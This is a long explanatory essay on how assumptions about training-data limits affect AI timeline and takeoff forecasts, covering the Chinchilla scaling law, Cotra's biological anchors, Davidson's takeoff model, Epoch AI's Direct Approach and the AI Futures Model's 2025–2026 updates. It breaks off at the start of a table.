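# How assumptions about data limits enter AI timeline and takeoff forecasts

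## How a forecast turns computing power and data into a date

An AI timeline forecast predicts when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as the ability to do all of the programming at a leading AI company. A takeoff forecast predicts how long AI will take to get from one advanced milestone to a much higher one. Quantitative forecasts usually start from the computing power that developers use for training and the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it, both of which have grown steadily for years. Training also takes data, and forecasters agree much less about how to count it.

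Two forecasts can use the same projections for chips and spending and still give dates years apart, because one assumes that useful data will keep up with the hardware and the other does not. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports a similar dispute. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, expects the market to supply whatever data AI companies need. Tom Reed, formerly of the think tank GovAI, expects the need for data to slow an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement), because AI first needs data to master AI research.

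### What training consumes

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and the training software slightly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. A token is a unit of text that is, on average, a little shorter than an English word. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on, so lower is better.

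Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. For each token, the forward pass through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more per parameter. This gives the usual approximation C = 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed compute budget, a developer who chooses a larger model must therefore train it on fewer tokens.

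### The Chinchilla law

The standard account of that trade-off comes from a team at DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the pretraining loss.
- E, which they estimated at 1.69, is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
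- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. They estimated A at 406.4 and the exponent α at 0.34.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training data, with B at 410.7 and the exponent β at 0.28.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the idea against DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. From Gopher to Chinchilla, the formula's size term rises from about 0.05 to 0.08, but its data term falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so the loss drops by roughly 0.06. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

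The formula also shows how much data a bigger budget requires. For a given C, the number of tokens is C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone, and it is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Because α and β are close, the best ratio of D to N stays nearly constant as the budget grows. The usual figure is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) goes through the same derivation. Since the product of N and D is C/6, each grows roughly as the square root of C, and a hundredfold rise in compute requires about ten times the data. In the projections by Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with 1 billion parameters takes 1.21 × 10^20 FLOP and 20.2 billion tokens, and one with 10 billion takes 1.23 × 10^22 FLOP and 205.1 billion tokens.

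The factor of ten is approximate. Of the three methods Hoffmann and colleagues used to estimate how much data should grow, two give ten or slightly more, and the third, a fitted formula, gives about twelve. Kaplan and colleagues' earlier rule, from 2020, gives only about three and a half, so a forecaster who relied on it had much less reason to worry about text running out.

Later work has mostly supported the finding that data and model size should grow together. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, lists other studies that reached the same result, though one study it cites found that better data lowers the ideal number of tokens per parameter. In practice, developers often use well over 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they deliberately train small models on far more text than the rule recommends because small models are cheaper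 to run afterwards. This practice uses up text faster than the square-root rule implies.

If a developer has a hundred times Chinchilla's compute but no new text, and uses it all to train a larger model, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.87. Enlarging both the model and the data tenfold would use the same compute and lower the loss to about 1.81. An eightfold rise in compute, split evenly between model and data, would be enough to reach 1.87, so most of the hundredfold increase is wasted. I would not rely on the exact figures, because they extrapolate well beyond the models used to fit the formula. Those models also read less than one full pass of their data, so the formula doesn't account for repeated text. It covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, needs suitable tasks and a way to check the answers, and the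 number of web pages is a poor guide to how many such tasks are available.

### From compute needed to a year

Because a better algorithm can get the same result from fewer FLOP, forecasters usually multiply training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year and call the product effective compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated, from over 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. In the paper's method, an algorithm that learns as much with half the parameters doubles "effective parameters", and one that learns as much from half the tokens doubles "effective data". The growth rates of the two add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Software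 progress measured this way therefore already includes some reduction in the data needed.

The forecaster next has to estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires. The older approach uses the human brain as a guide. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky describes the best-known version, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. It starts from the cost of training a model about ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks people do. When Karnofsky wrote in 2021, that would have cost about a million trillion dollars. The report then projects cheaper computing, better software and larger budgets, and the forecast date is when the largest affordable training run meets the requirement.

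Newer forecasts base the requirement on the performance of existing models. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use three measures for full automation of coding: the length of programming task that AI can complete, the speed-up AI gives to human programmers, and AI companies' revenue. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing a single parameter for how much the growth in task length speeds up can move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Uncertainty about data adds to this uncertainty.

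Turning the requirement into a year then depends mostly on growth rates. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year when Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, examined the limits to scaling in 2024. If better software halves the compute needed for a given result every eight months, it contributes a further factor of about 2.8 a year, so effective compute would grow about elevenfold a year. If a milestone needs a million times today's effective compute, developers would reach it in a little under six years at that rate. If scarce data held the combined growth to fourfold a year, they would need ten years. Physical lead times also add some delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year and building a data centre takes one to two years.

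To estimate effective compute, a forecaster must judge how much more efficient one algorithm is than another, which requires choosing a measure on which the two count as equally capable. An appendix to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* makes this point and adds that the idea of training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Data adds to the difficulty because two models with equal compute and different data can differ in ability, and a single number can't show why.

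### Four ways to treat data

The simplest way to treat data limits in a forecast is to leave them out. The biological anchors report counts the computing power needed for a vast number of practice attempts, but assumes that someone can supply the attempts. Karnofsky describes this as the assumption that "computing power is the bottleneck", and says it could be wrong because it may prove prohibitively hard to give an AI enough tries at the key task. If so, the forecast date is too early.

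Other forecasters assume that data grows in step with software progress. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has no separate variable for data, implicitly treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. One argument for this approach is that software progress, as Davidson defines it in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so a forecaster who extrapolates it need not assume an ever larger amount of text. But Davidson also thinks it quite plausible that a large fraction of the measured efficiency gains came from better data. If he is right, anyone who extends the historical trend is implicitly assuming that data will keep improving at the old rate.

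A third option is to cap data at the available stock. The forecaster estimates how many usable tokens will exist and works out the largest training run they could support. At 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, and C = 6ND becomes C = 0.3D². For 400 trillion tokens, the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2030, that comes to about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 6 × 10^28. Because D is squared, a tenfold uncertainty about the stock becomes a hundredfold uncertainty about the training run's compute. A cap changes the date only if it is the lowest limit in the model. Epoch AI compared data with electric power, chip production and the time signals need to pass through a very large model, and expected power to run short first.

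Finally, a forecaster can run a model without any data limit and adjust the date by judgement afterwards. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project did this in December 2025, when he moved his median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because of possible data bottlenecks and partly because of unknown errors in the model. This method lets him include considerations that nobody knows how to write as an equation, but readers cannot tell how much of the delay is due to data. The treatments can also overlap, since the model he adjusted already had data growing in step with algorithms.

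### Why the dates are not comparable

Forecasts also differ in which milestone they date. Cotra's report forecasts transformative AI, which it defines as AI whose effect on the world would be at least comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The AI Futures Project instead defines its milestones by what AI can do. An Automated Coder can replace the entire coding staff of a leading developer. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also do the rest of AI research, including choosing which experiments to run. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence has twice the lead over the best humans that they have over the median professional.

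An Automated Coder could arrive years before superintelligence. In December 2025, Lifland estimated a 30% chance that the gap would be under one year and a 60% chance that it would be under three. Data may also matter more for some milestones than for others. Forethought observes that there is plenty of data on coding but much less that demonstrates good research judgement. A data shortage could therefore delay the automation of research while barely changing the date for an Automated Coder.

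The date of a forecast matters as much as the milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 when the AI Futures Model came out. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and by the August 2026 update it was November 2027. In the August update, Lifland and colleagues used one model with their own separate parameters and judgement. Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three August medians assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader who compared this with Lifland's August median, without knowing when each forecast was made, would think the harder milestone was expected more than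 two years before the easier one.

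## Forecasting models that leave data out

Between 2020 and 2025, researchers at Epoch AI and at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published four models that use growth in computing power to forecast advanced AI. None of the models allows a shortage of data to delay its arrival, an omission the researchers knew about. Ajeya Cotra worked out how much data a training run would need, but not whether anyone could supply it. Tom Davidson listed data among the things his model leaves out, and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argued that compute would run short before data did.

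### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and then the year a developer could afford that much. Cotra counted AI as transformative if it would make the world economy double about every two and a half years instead of every 25.

She started from the human brain. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that a computer would need about 10^15 FLOP per second to match it. Cotra raised this to 10^16, mainly because the things people design tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. She then assumed that the model would have about as many parameters for its speed as existing neural networks do, which gave about 3 × 10^14. Her formula for the training cost is:

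Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the compute the model uses in each second of activity at human speed, about 10^16 FLOP.
- H is the effective horizon length, meaning how many seconds the model must act before it finds out whether it did well.
- P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train that many. Cotra took K and α from theory and from experiments on how the need for data grows with model size.

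Deciding what counts as a data point is difficult. On the AXRP podcast in May 2021, Cotra gave the example of a language model, which gets feedback after every word. A model that plays StarCraft may get feedback only at the end of a ten-minute game, and someone working on a hard maths problem may spend an hour on it before looking up the answer. Cotra thought this interval, called the horizon, could plausibly be anywhere from one second to several years, and described it as her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median compute requirement ranges from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon.

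Three of Cotra's six "anchors" are the short, medium and long horizons. A fourth is the computation a brain does while a child grows up, about 10^24 FLOP, and a fifth is the computation done by the brains of all our ancestors over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. The sixth assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra weighted the six by how plausible she found them. Assuming spending on a training run could rise to about 1% of GDP, her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

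The formula implies a very large amount of data. Dividing 10^31 FLOP by 10^16 FLOP per second gives 10^15 seconds of experience, or about 32 million years. An AI model that spent that time reading four words a second, a human pace, would read 4 × 10^15 words. That is at least ten times the 400 trillion tokens at the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2030. At 10^38 FLOP, the result is more than 300 trillion years. These are rough figures for 2020 methods, and better algorithms would reduce them. But Cotra uses the amount of data only to calculate the cost of the training run. In her forecast, the data is available once a developer can pay for the compute.

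Cotra took up the objection in Part 4 of the report, under the heading "What if training data or environments will be a bottleneck?" An environment here is a setting, such as a game or a simulated world, in which a model can act and get feedback. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a forum post whose discussion quotes her answer at length, questions the part about the compute needed to run an environment. Cotra considered this compute negligible for text, code, images or video. She was less sure about simulated worlds, but noted that game engines use roughly as much compute as the AI agents that play in them, and saw no reason for that to get worse. She also thought, though not confidently, that some abstract mathematical environments might need very little compute and still be rich enough to train a transformative model. She therefore added no term for environments to the formula.

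The post's objection is that a world rich enough to repeat evolution might take as much compute to simulate as the brains living in it. According to one reply, 4 × 10^24 FLOP per second wouldn't change Cotra's total much, yet would provide about 10^10 FLOP per second for every square metre of the Earth's surface. That is roughly one good graphics card for each ten-metre square. This may well answer the objection, but someone would still have to build an environment that rewards the right skills, and having enough compute doesn't guarantee that anyone can.

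Cotra acknowledged in the AXRP interview that transformative AI could arrive later than her model implied, because data and environments might not be ready when the compute was. She expected factors outside the model to matter less than the uncertainty within it, where estimates of the compute needed spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. The closest the model comes to allowing for data is a probability that none of its six anchors would be enough, which she set at 10% for 2020, falling to 3% by 2100. She included it mainly to cover the possible need for a breakthrough.

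A practical reason for leaving data out is that compute can be counted in FLOP, while nobody has a similar unit for environments. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that treating compute as a key bottleneck lets a forecaster replace a vague question about AI with one about a measurable quantity.

### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extends Cotra's framework but focuses mainly on takeoff. He estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them.

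Davidson calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. His best guess is that moving from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he considers anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. This would take eight years if human investment alone drove progress, at about half an order of magnitude a year. A more careful simulation that includes some bottlenecks gives about 12 years. Davidson then lets AI do a growing share of the work in software research, hardware research and the wider economy, which shortens the estimate to about five years. When he ran the simulation many times with different inputs, the median was about three years.

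He lists among the framework's limitations that it models "software and compute as inputs to AI development, but not data/environments." Trent Kannegieter discussed the quality of available data in *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*.

Davidson's model tracks only the product of physical compute and software efficiency, so it treats alike two cases that could require very different amounts of data. Suppose that two of the four orders of magnitude come from physical compute and two from better software. By the Chinchilla rule, the hundredfold rise in physical compute calls for about ten times as much data, which the developer would have three years to find in a median takeoff. If all four orders of magnitude came from better software, the developer might not need any more data.

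The model also gives a date. Davidson's median for AGI, which he defines as AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, was 2043. The comparable figure from Cotra's framework was 2053. Both use the same estimates of the compute needed for training, with a median of about 10^36 FLOP using 2020 algorithms, so the ten years come from how quickly developers get there. Open Philanthropy's summary gives three reasons:

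- Davidson allows developers to spend more on the largest training run.
- He includes the speed-up from AI that does part of the research and raises economic output.
- He allows for the possibility that developers could reach full automation sooner by using enormous amounts of compute to run their AI, as well as to train it.

Partial automation seems to matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (Barnett, May 2023) reports that full automation arrives around 2040 with Davidson's default settings, but in 2053 when the effects of partial automation are switched off. The match with Cotra's date is partly a coincidence, since a single run with default settings is not a median over many runs.

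Scarce data could weaken two of the three reasons. A larger training run normally needs more data, so a bigger budget helps less if the developer can't find enough. Automated researchers can make progress only as fast as the slowest thing they depend on allows, and in Davidson's model they never have to wait for data. Scarce data doesn't weaken the remaining reason, running more copies of a finished model, because that needs no new training data.

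### The Direct Approach and GATE

Barnett and his Epoch AI colleague Tamay Besiroglu developed the Direct Approach in 2023. It works from the Chinchilla law, so it needs no estimate of the brain's computing power. They assume that if nobody can tell an AI's scientific papers from those of human experts, the AI is at least as competent as the experts. The gap between a model's loss and the minimum loss, E, measures how far its predictions are from real text. As that gap shrinks, a judge has to read more tokens to tell the AI's writing from a human's. A forecaster can therefore choose how many tokens of the AI's writing must pass as human, work out the loss this requires, and use the Chinchilla law to find the compute needed to reach it.

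Epoch AI turned this into a timeline model. It took the length of a typical scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, as a guide and used a range from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. It also assumed that human judges are slower than a perfect judge by a median factor of 53, so for a 5,600-token paper the AI would have to fool a perfect judge for only about 105 tokens. Epoch AI called the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective number in the model. Because other ways of building transformative AI might need less compute, it treated the result as a loose upper limit and adjusted it downwards.

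For each year, the model multiplies projected spending on a training run by the FLOP a dollar buys and by the improvement in algorithms. It predicts transformative AI in the first year that the product exceeds the compute required. Epoch AI ran this calculation many times with different inputs, and the version it last revised in January 2024 gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029. The median depends heavily on recent investment trends, because in October 2023 Epoch AI raised its assumption for spending growth from 34–91% a year to 146–246% a year. Epoch AI warned that the output was not its authors' overall view.

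The Direct Approach drops data at a later step than Davidson's model does. Under the Chinchilla law, no model can reach a very low loss without a great many tokens. But the Direct Approach converts the required loss into FLOP, and its test for arrival only compares the FLOP required with the FLOP available, without checking whether enough tokens exist.

The number of training tokens can be estimated even when a forecast leaves it out. Barnett's estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI centred on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size would use about 18,000 trillion tokens, or 45 times the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2030. If better algorithms reduced the physical compute to 10^29 FLOP and the ratio stayed the same, the run would use about 580 trillion tokens, which is much closer to what may be available. Whether the forecast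 requires more text than exists therefore depends mostly on how much better algorithms reduce the physical compute, and on whether they also reduce the data needed.

In May 2023, Barnett's personal median for transformative AI was 2045, much later than 2029, and he gave a 47% chance of it arriving before 2043. He counted AI as transformative only once its effects had appeared, for example when world output rose 30% above its previous peak within a year, and he allowed for regulation, war and errors in his model. The Direct Approach instead estimates when someone could train the AI. His distribution also had a long tail, with 2029 as the single most likely year.

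Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, builds a compute-based model of AI development into a model of the whole economy. More compute and better algorithms let AI do a larger share of tasks. This raises output, some of which is reinvested in chips and research. Users choose the assumptions and compare the resulting paths, so GATE has no headline median to compare with the others. AI development in GATE depends on compute and algorithms, and investment can increase both without any spending on data.

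### Can money buy the data?

The main defence of these models is that a developer rich enough to buy the compute can also buy the data. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on compute for one training run. Another $1 billion would pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to write examples, check answers and build environments. The company needs to succeed at only one task with transformative effects, such as automating scientific research. If data did become the main obstacle, money and talent would shift towards solving it.

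The budget is realistic, but it would pay for only a small fraction of the data needed. At 2,000 working hours a year, those professionals would produce 20 million hours of work, or about 7 × 10^10 seconds. Cotra's lowest median estimate for training a brain-sized model is about 10^15 seconds of experience, roughly 14,000 times as much. Even a far larger payroll could not supply that directly. The defence works only if a small amount of expert data can build on a large amount of cheap data, or if experts can build environments in which the AI practises millions of times by itself.

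Barnett's argument in Epoch AI's compute-based framework partly fills this gap. After pretraining, a language model needs relatively little data for a particular task. If the model can learn most of what the task requires from general text, a developer can make up for scarce task data with more pretraining. Barnett thought the success of models such as GPT-4 showed that this worked well for intellectual tasks. He was less sure about robotics, where skills learned in simulation may not carry over to the real world. He also accepted that a shortage of high-quality data for some essential tasks could delay widespread automation, but doubted that the delay would last 30 years or more.

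Barnett also makes a weaker argument that compute should generally be the greater bottleneck because, under the Chinchilla rule, the need for data grows more slowly than compute. But whether something runs short depends on its supply as well as on how fast demand grows. If compute grows fourfold a year, a developer needs twice as much data each year. Chip makers can build more factories, but people don't write twice as much text every year. Demand that doubles every year will eventually exceed a nearly fixed supply, so the argument depends on how large the supply is at the start. Barnett cited a 2022 estimate that low-quality internet text would last until at least 2030 and possibly 2050. He also expected synthetic data, and training on images and video, to help.

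Critics of Cotra's report made the deeper objection that next-word prediction was a lucky case. People had already written trillions of words for their own reasons, and each word provides a training example with the right answer attached, so it was obvious what to do with more compute. Few other tasks come with so much ready-made training data. Companies can buy translations or labelled videos, but those may be familiar examples because they are easy to buy. It is also unclear how much a model can learn from a body of text. A model that perfectly predicts the answers at the back of a physics textbook must be able to solve the exercises, but there may be too few textbooks for it to learn physics that way.

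Defenders of these models sometimes answer that humans become intelligent without reading trillions of words. This shows that learning from much less data is possible, but not that current methods can do it. A newborn's brain is already the product of a very long evolutionary search. Similarly, Cotra gave little weight to the anchor based on a human childhood because the models she knew of always took longer to learn a task than people did.

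Developers have since found ways to use compute that don't depend on more web text. Forethought notes that companies now pay experts to record how they carry out tasks and build environments for reinforcement learning. In November 2026, METR reported that public models succeeded half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Anyone who expected progress to stop once next-word prediction ran out of text was therefore too pessimistic. The critics' concern still has merit for tasks whose results are hard to check, because a company can't run a program to tell the AI whether its research idea is good.

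Cotra suggested testing how much the horizon matters by training a model on a puzzle game whose levels each take people about an hour and give no feedback until the end. If the model needed less training than an hour-long horizon implied, she would give more weight to short horizons. She added that the hardest part would be finding a game with enough levels, which is itself a data problem. No public model provides a clean test of this kind, but models that began by predicting single words can now do work lasting many hours, which seems to favour short horizons.

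Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues instead that the anchor with a horizon of seconds is ruled out, because AI can already do tasks lasting hours without being AGI. This confuses the length of the tasks a model can complete with the time it must wait for feedback during training, and Cotra's formula uses only the waiting time.

### What became of the dates

By 2026, Cotra's original date looked much too late. In 2022 she had already moved her median for transformative AI to 2040. Astral Codex Ten puts most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s and attributes the error mainly to Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but later measurements put the figure at about 200%. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 14 and the second by about 59,000.

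Her assumption came mostly from one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 result had halved about every 16 months. She then slowed the rate further, because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at transformative AI. She said she had spent less time on this part than on any other main component of the model.

Davidson's model had a similar problem. In 2025, John Crox reran it using Epoch AI's newer measurements, which showed effective compute growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original interactive model. (Astral Codex Ten, using slightly different components, gives 10.7 and 3.6.) This change alone moved the predicted date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034.

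Crox also changed the amount of compute required. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and worked upwards using Davidson's estimate of how much harder the remaining tasks are. This reduced the requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. With both changes, the model gave a date of late 2028. After considering faster and slower scenarios, Crox settled on about 2030. Epoch AI's growth rates account for only about half of the change, though Astral Codex Ten credits the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers. The rest depends on the 2.5% estimate, which is much harder to measure than the growth rates.

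The Direct Approach did not need such a large correction, partly because Epoch AI revised it late in 2023, when spending was already growing quickly. Its median for transformative AI is still 2029.

So far, the models that ignored data have forecast advanced AI too late. This is some evidence against a severe data shortage in the early 2020s, but little evidence about a moderate one. An error of more than three orders of magnitude in algorithmic progress could easily hide a delay of a few years caused by data. Crox's faster growth rate may also include past gains from better data.

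Crox left data out of his forecast, though he did consider it as a limit on the size of training runs. He expected electric power to become a serious constraint at about 10^29 FLOP of physical compute and data to become one at about 10^30, mostly after 2030. He forecast full automation at about the time those limits begin to matter, so if the other parts of his forecast were delayed by a few years, he would have to include data.

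## Forecasters who moved their dates because of data

Trent Kannegieter and Eli Lifland both argued for later dates than a model gave, partly because of data. Kannegieter, who reviewed Davidson's takeoff model in 2023, thought data problems could add years but gave no number. Lifland's adjustment, made in December 2025, was about a year and a half, but it also covers possible errors in the AI Futures Model.

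### Kannegieter's review of Davidson

Kannegieter gave five reasons to expect full automation later than Davidson did. The first was that good training data could become scarcer, which he thought might happen in several ways.

One concern was that AI-written text would fill the web. Developers collect training text from the internet, so later models would learn partly from the output of earlier ones, including their mistakes. Kannegieter compared this to repeatedly photographing a photograph. If each copy keeps 90% of the detail, less than half remains after seven copies. Paying people to write new data might not help, because 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, were using language models to do their tasks, according to a finding he cited. The photograph comparison seems too pessimistic, though, because developers still have the text they collected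 before chatbots became common, so AI-written text mainly threatens the supply of new material.

Copyright was another threat. Kannegieter thought large technology companies could easily afford fines, but a court might ban models trained on unlawfully copied work. Publishers could also withhold material, and The New York Times had already acted to keep its articles out of some training sets. Whole professions might do the same. Hollywood's actors and writers had gone on strike partly because they feared being replaced by AI trained on their past work. Kannegieter thought most professions had little chance of winning limits on the use of their work for training, but that American healthcare, which made up 18% of US GDP, had a better chance.

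Davidson concluded that these problems could set timelines back "by years", leave many sectors out of reach of automation, or both. His end point is AI that can do all cognitive tasks, so one large sector that kept its records private could delay the final date. That would delay the automation of AI research much less, because AI research doesn't need data such as medical records.

The five-year figure in the review comes from Kannegieter's argument about parallel research. Davidson's interactive model has a setting for how much effort is lost when many people work on the same problem at once. At the default of 0.7, ten times the research counts as about five times as much (10^0.7). Kannegieter argued for a much lower value. At 0.1, ten times the research counts as only about 1.3 times as much, and the date for full automation moves from 2040 to 2045. One commenter tried the same change with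 other settings and got a delay of only two or three years.

Kannegieter couldn't run the same test for data, because Davidson's model has no data setting. A user could imitate a data shortage by raising the amount of compute required or slowing the growth of software efficiency. But the user would first have to decide how much compute a given shortage corresponds to, which is the hard part.

In reply, Davidson raised synthetic data, training data produced by AI models. Kannegieter agreed that breakthroughs there would help, but thought it would be hard to make each example true to the real world and to give the whole collection a realistic mix of cases. For example, a set of invented medical records could contain only believable patients and still have far too few with rare diseases. The first problem is much smaller for code and formal mathematics, because a computer can run the program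 or check the proof.

Another commenter thought developers already had more data and compute than their algorithms could use well, and expected AI-assisted researchers to find designs that need far less of both. Kannegieter agreed that such designs would solve the problem but thought they were still a major breakthrough or two away. He named robotics and specialised knowledge as areas where good data was already scarce.

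### What the AI Futures Model assumes

The AI Futures Model has no data setting either. The December 2025 version first estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of coding task that AI can complete. It then simulates how quickly a leading company gets there. A reader's summary in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forum version of the announcement, reduces the growth of effective compute to two equations:

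E = C × S

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

- E is effective compute, C is training compute and S is software efficiency.
- R is research effort. It depends on coding labour, the compute available for experiments, and "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
- β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

In this model, better data can raise capability only through S. If AI researchers make S grow five times as fast, any part of S that comes from better data also grows five times as fast, although the equations don't represent the people, experiments or records that would have to supply that data. This is what Lifland meant when he wrote that the model implicitly treats data progress as proportional to algorithmic progress.

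The assumption does little harm for the recent past, because the measured trend already includes whatever developers gained from data. It becomes riskier when AI speeds up the research. An AI model might rewrite a training algorithm in an afternoon, but it can't get the results of a two-year clinical trial any sooner.

How much this matters depends on the share of software progress that comes from data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may explain most of it. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that forecasters should therefore treat compute, algorithms and data as three separate terms. There is also evidence that algorithms have improved without better data. A commenter on the forum version pointed to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which the record time had fallen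 about 25-fold in under two years. He took this as proof that pretraining can improve without better data, though he thought the gains might be slowing. The contest covers only small-scale pretraining, so it can't show how much expert-written examples or reinforcement learning tasks have improved frontier models.

### How much of Lifland's adjustment is due to data

AI Futures Project doesn't say in its announcement how much of Lifland's year and a half is for data and how much is for unknown errors. It refers readers to a supplement for the full list of adjustments he considered.

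Lifland's wording suggests that data played a fairly small part. He guessed that modelling it would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. He also acknowledged that data might be less of a constraint than the model implies.

Lifland had a more definite reason to allow for unknown errors. The project's previous model had predicted a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than an Automated Coder, in December 2028. His own median was 2030, and by December 2025 he thought his date looked better than the model's. That correction was between one and two years, and he wanted a smaller one for the new model, which the team had tested more thoroughly. Based on these statements, data could account for a few months to about a year of the new correction, but that is a rough inference.

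Lifland also made some allowance for data inside the model, so its full effect on his forecast may exceed the year and a half. A commenter had argued that tasks that are hard to write for a benchmark are also hard to write for training, and that METR's longest tasks took only about 16 hours. Lifland replied that he accounted for this partly by moving his final date later for data bottlenecks and partly through the parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of task length becomes.

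The model's date is very sensitive to that parameter, as METR also found. Kokotajlo expected each doubling to be easier than the last. When he assumed instead that every doubling would be equally hard, and kept his other settings, the date for an Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. Even a small allowance for data in this parameter could therefore delay the date more than the explicit adjustment does.

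Lifland also moved the date by which an Automated Coder is 90% likely, from 2062 in the model to 2085. A data problem that took decades to solve would affect this date more than the median, but he didn't say how much of the extra 23 years was due to data.

His adjustments had the opposite effect on his forecast for a later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In January 2026, his median for it was January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's. He thought the model made takeoff too slow because it left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. For this milestone, those omissions outweighed his concerns about data and unknown errors.

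### Kokotajlo on data efficiency

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-forecasters, was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current AI, since developers had overcome many supposed limits over the previous ten years. His two exceptions were continual learning (the ability to keep learning while in use) and data efficiency (how much a model learns from a given amount of data). He thought developers had made some progress on both, but wouldn't have been surprised if it was only a small fraction of the distance to human level. He also thought it plausible that they would cover the rest within a few years.

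He doubted that AI needs either ability to automate AI research. He thought developers could plausibly do it with much larger versions of current systems, trained in far more varied reinforcement learning environments, many with much longer tasks. A company could also make up for poor data efficiency by learning from all its deployed agents at once. He expected breakthroughs in data efficiency and continual learning soon after AI had greatly accelerated research.

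This still requires a lot of data, but of a different kind. Someone has to build the environments and find ways to score long tasks, and the deployed agents have to produce records that are useful for training. Kokotajlo's argument works if AI can do much of this work itself, which is easier for coding than for research questions whose answers take months to check.

For his own forecast, Kokotajlo moved the model's median for an Automated Coder from 2029 to 2030. The project later gave his December figure as late 2029. He cited caution and several doubts about the model and its evidence, but didn't say how much of the one-year delay, if any, was due to data efficiency.

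### The 2026 updates

The revisions that followed were often as large as Lifland's whole adjustment or larger, and in the opposite direction.

| Forecast for an Automated Coder | Change in median | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
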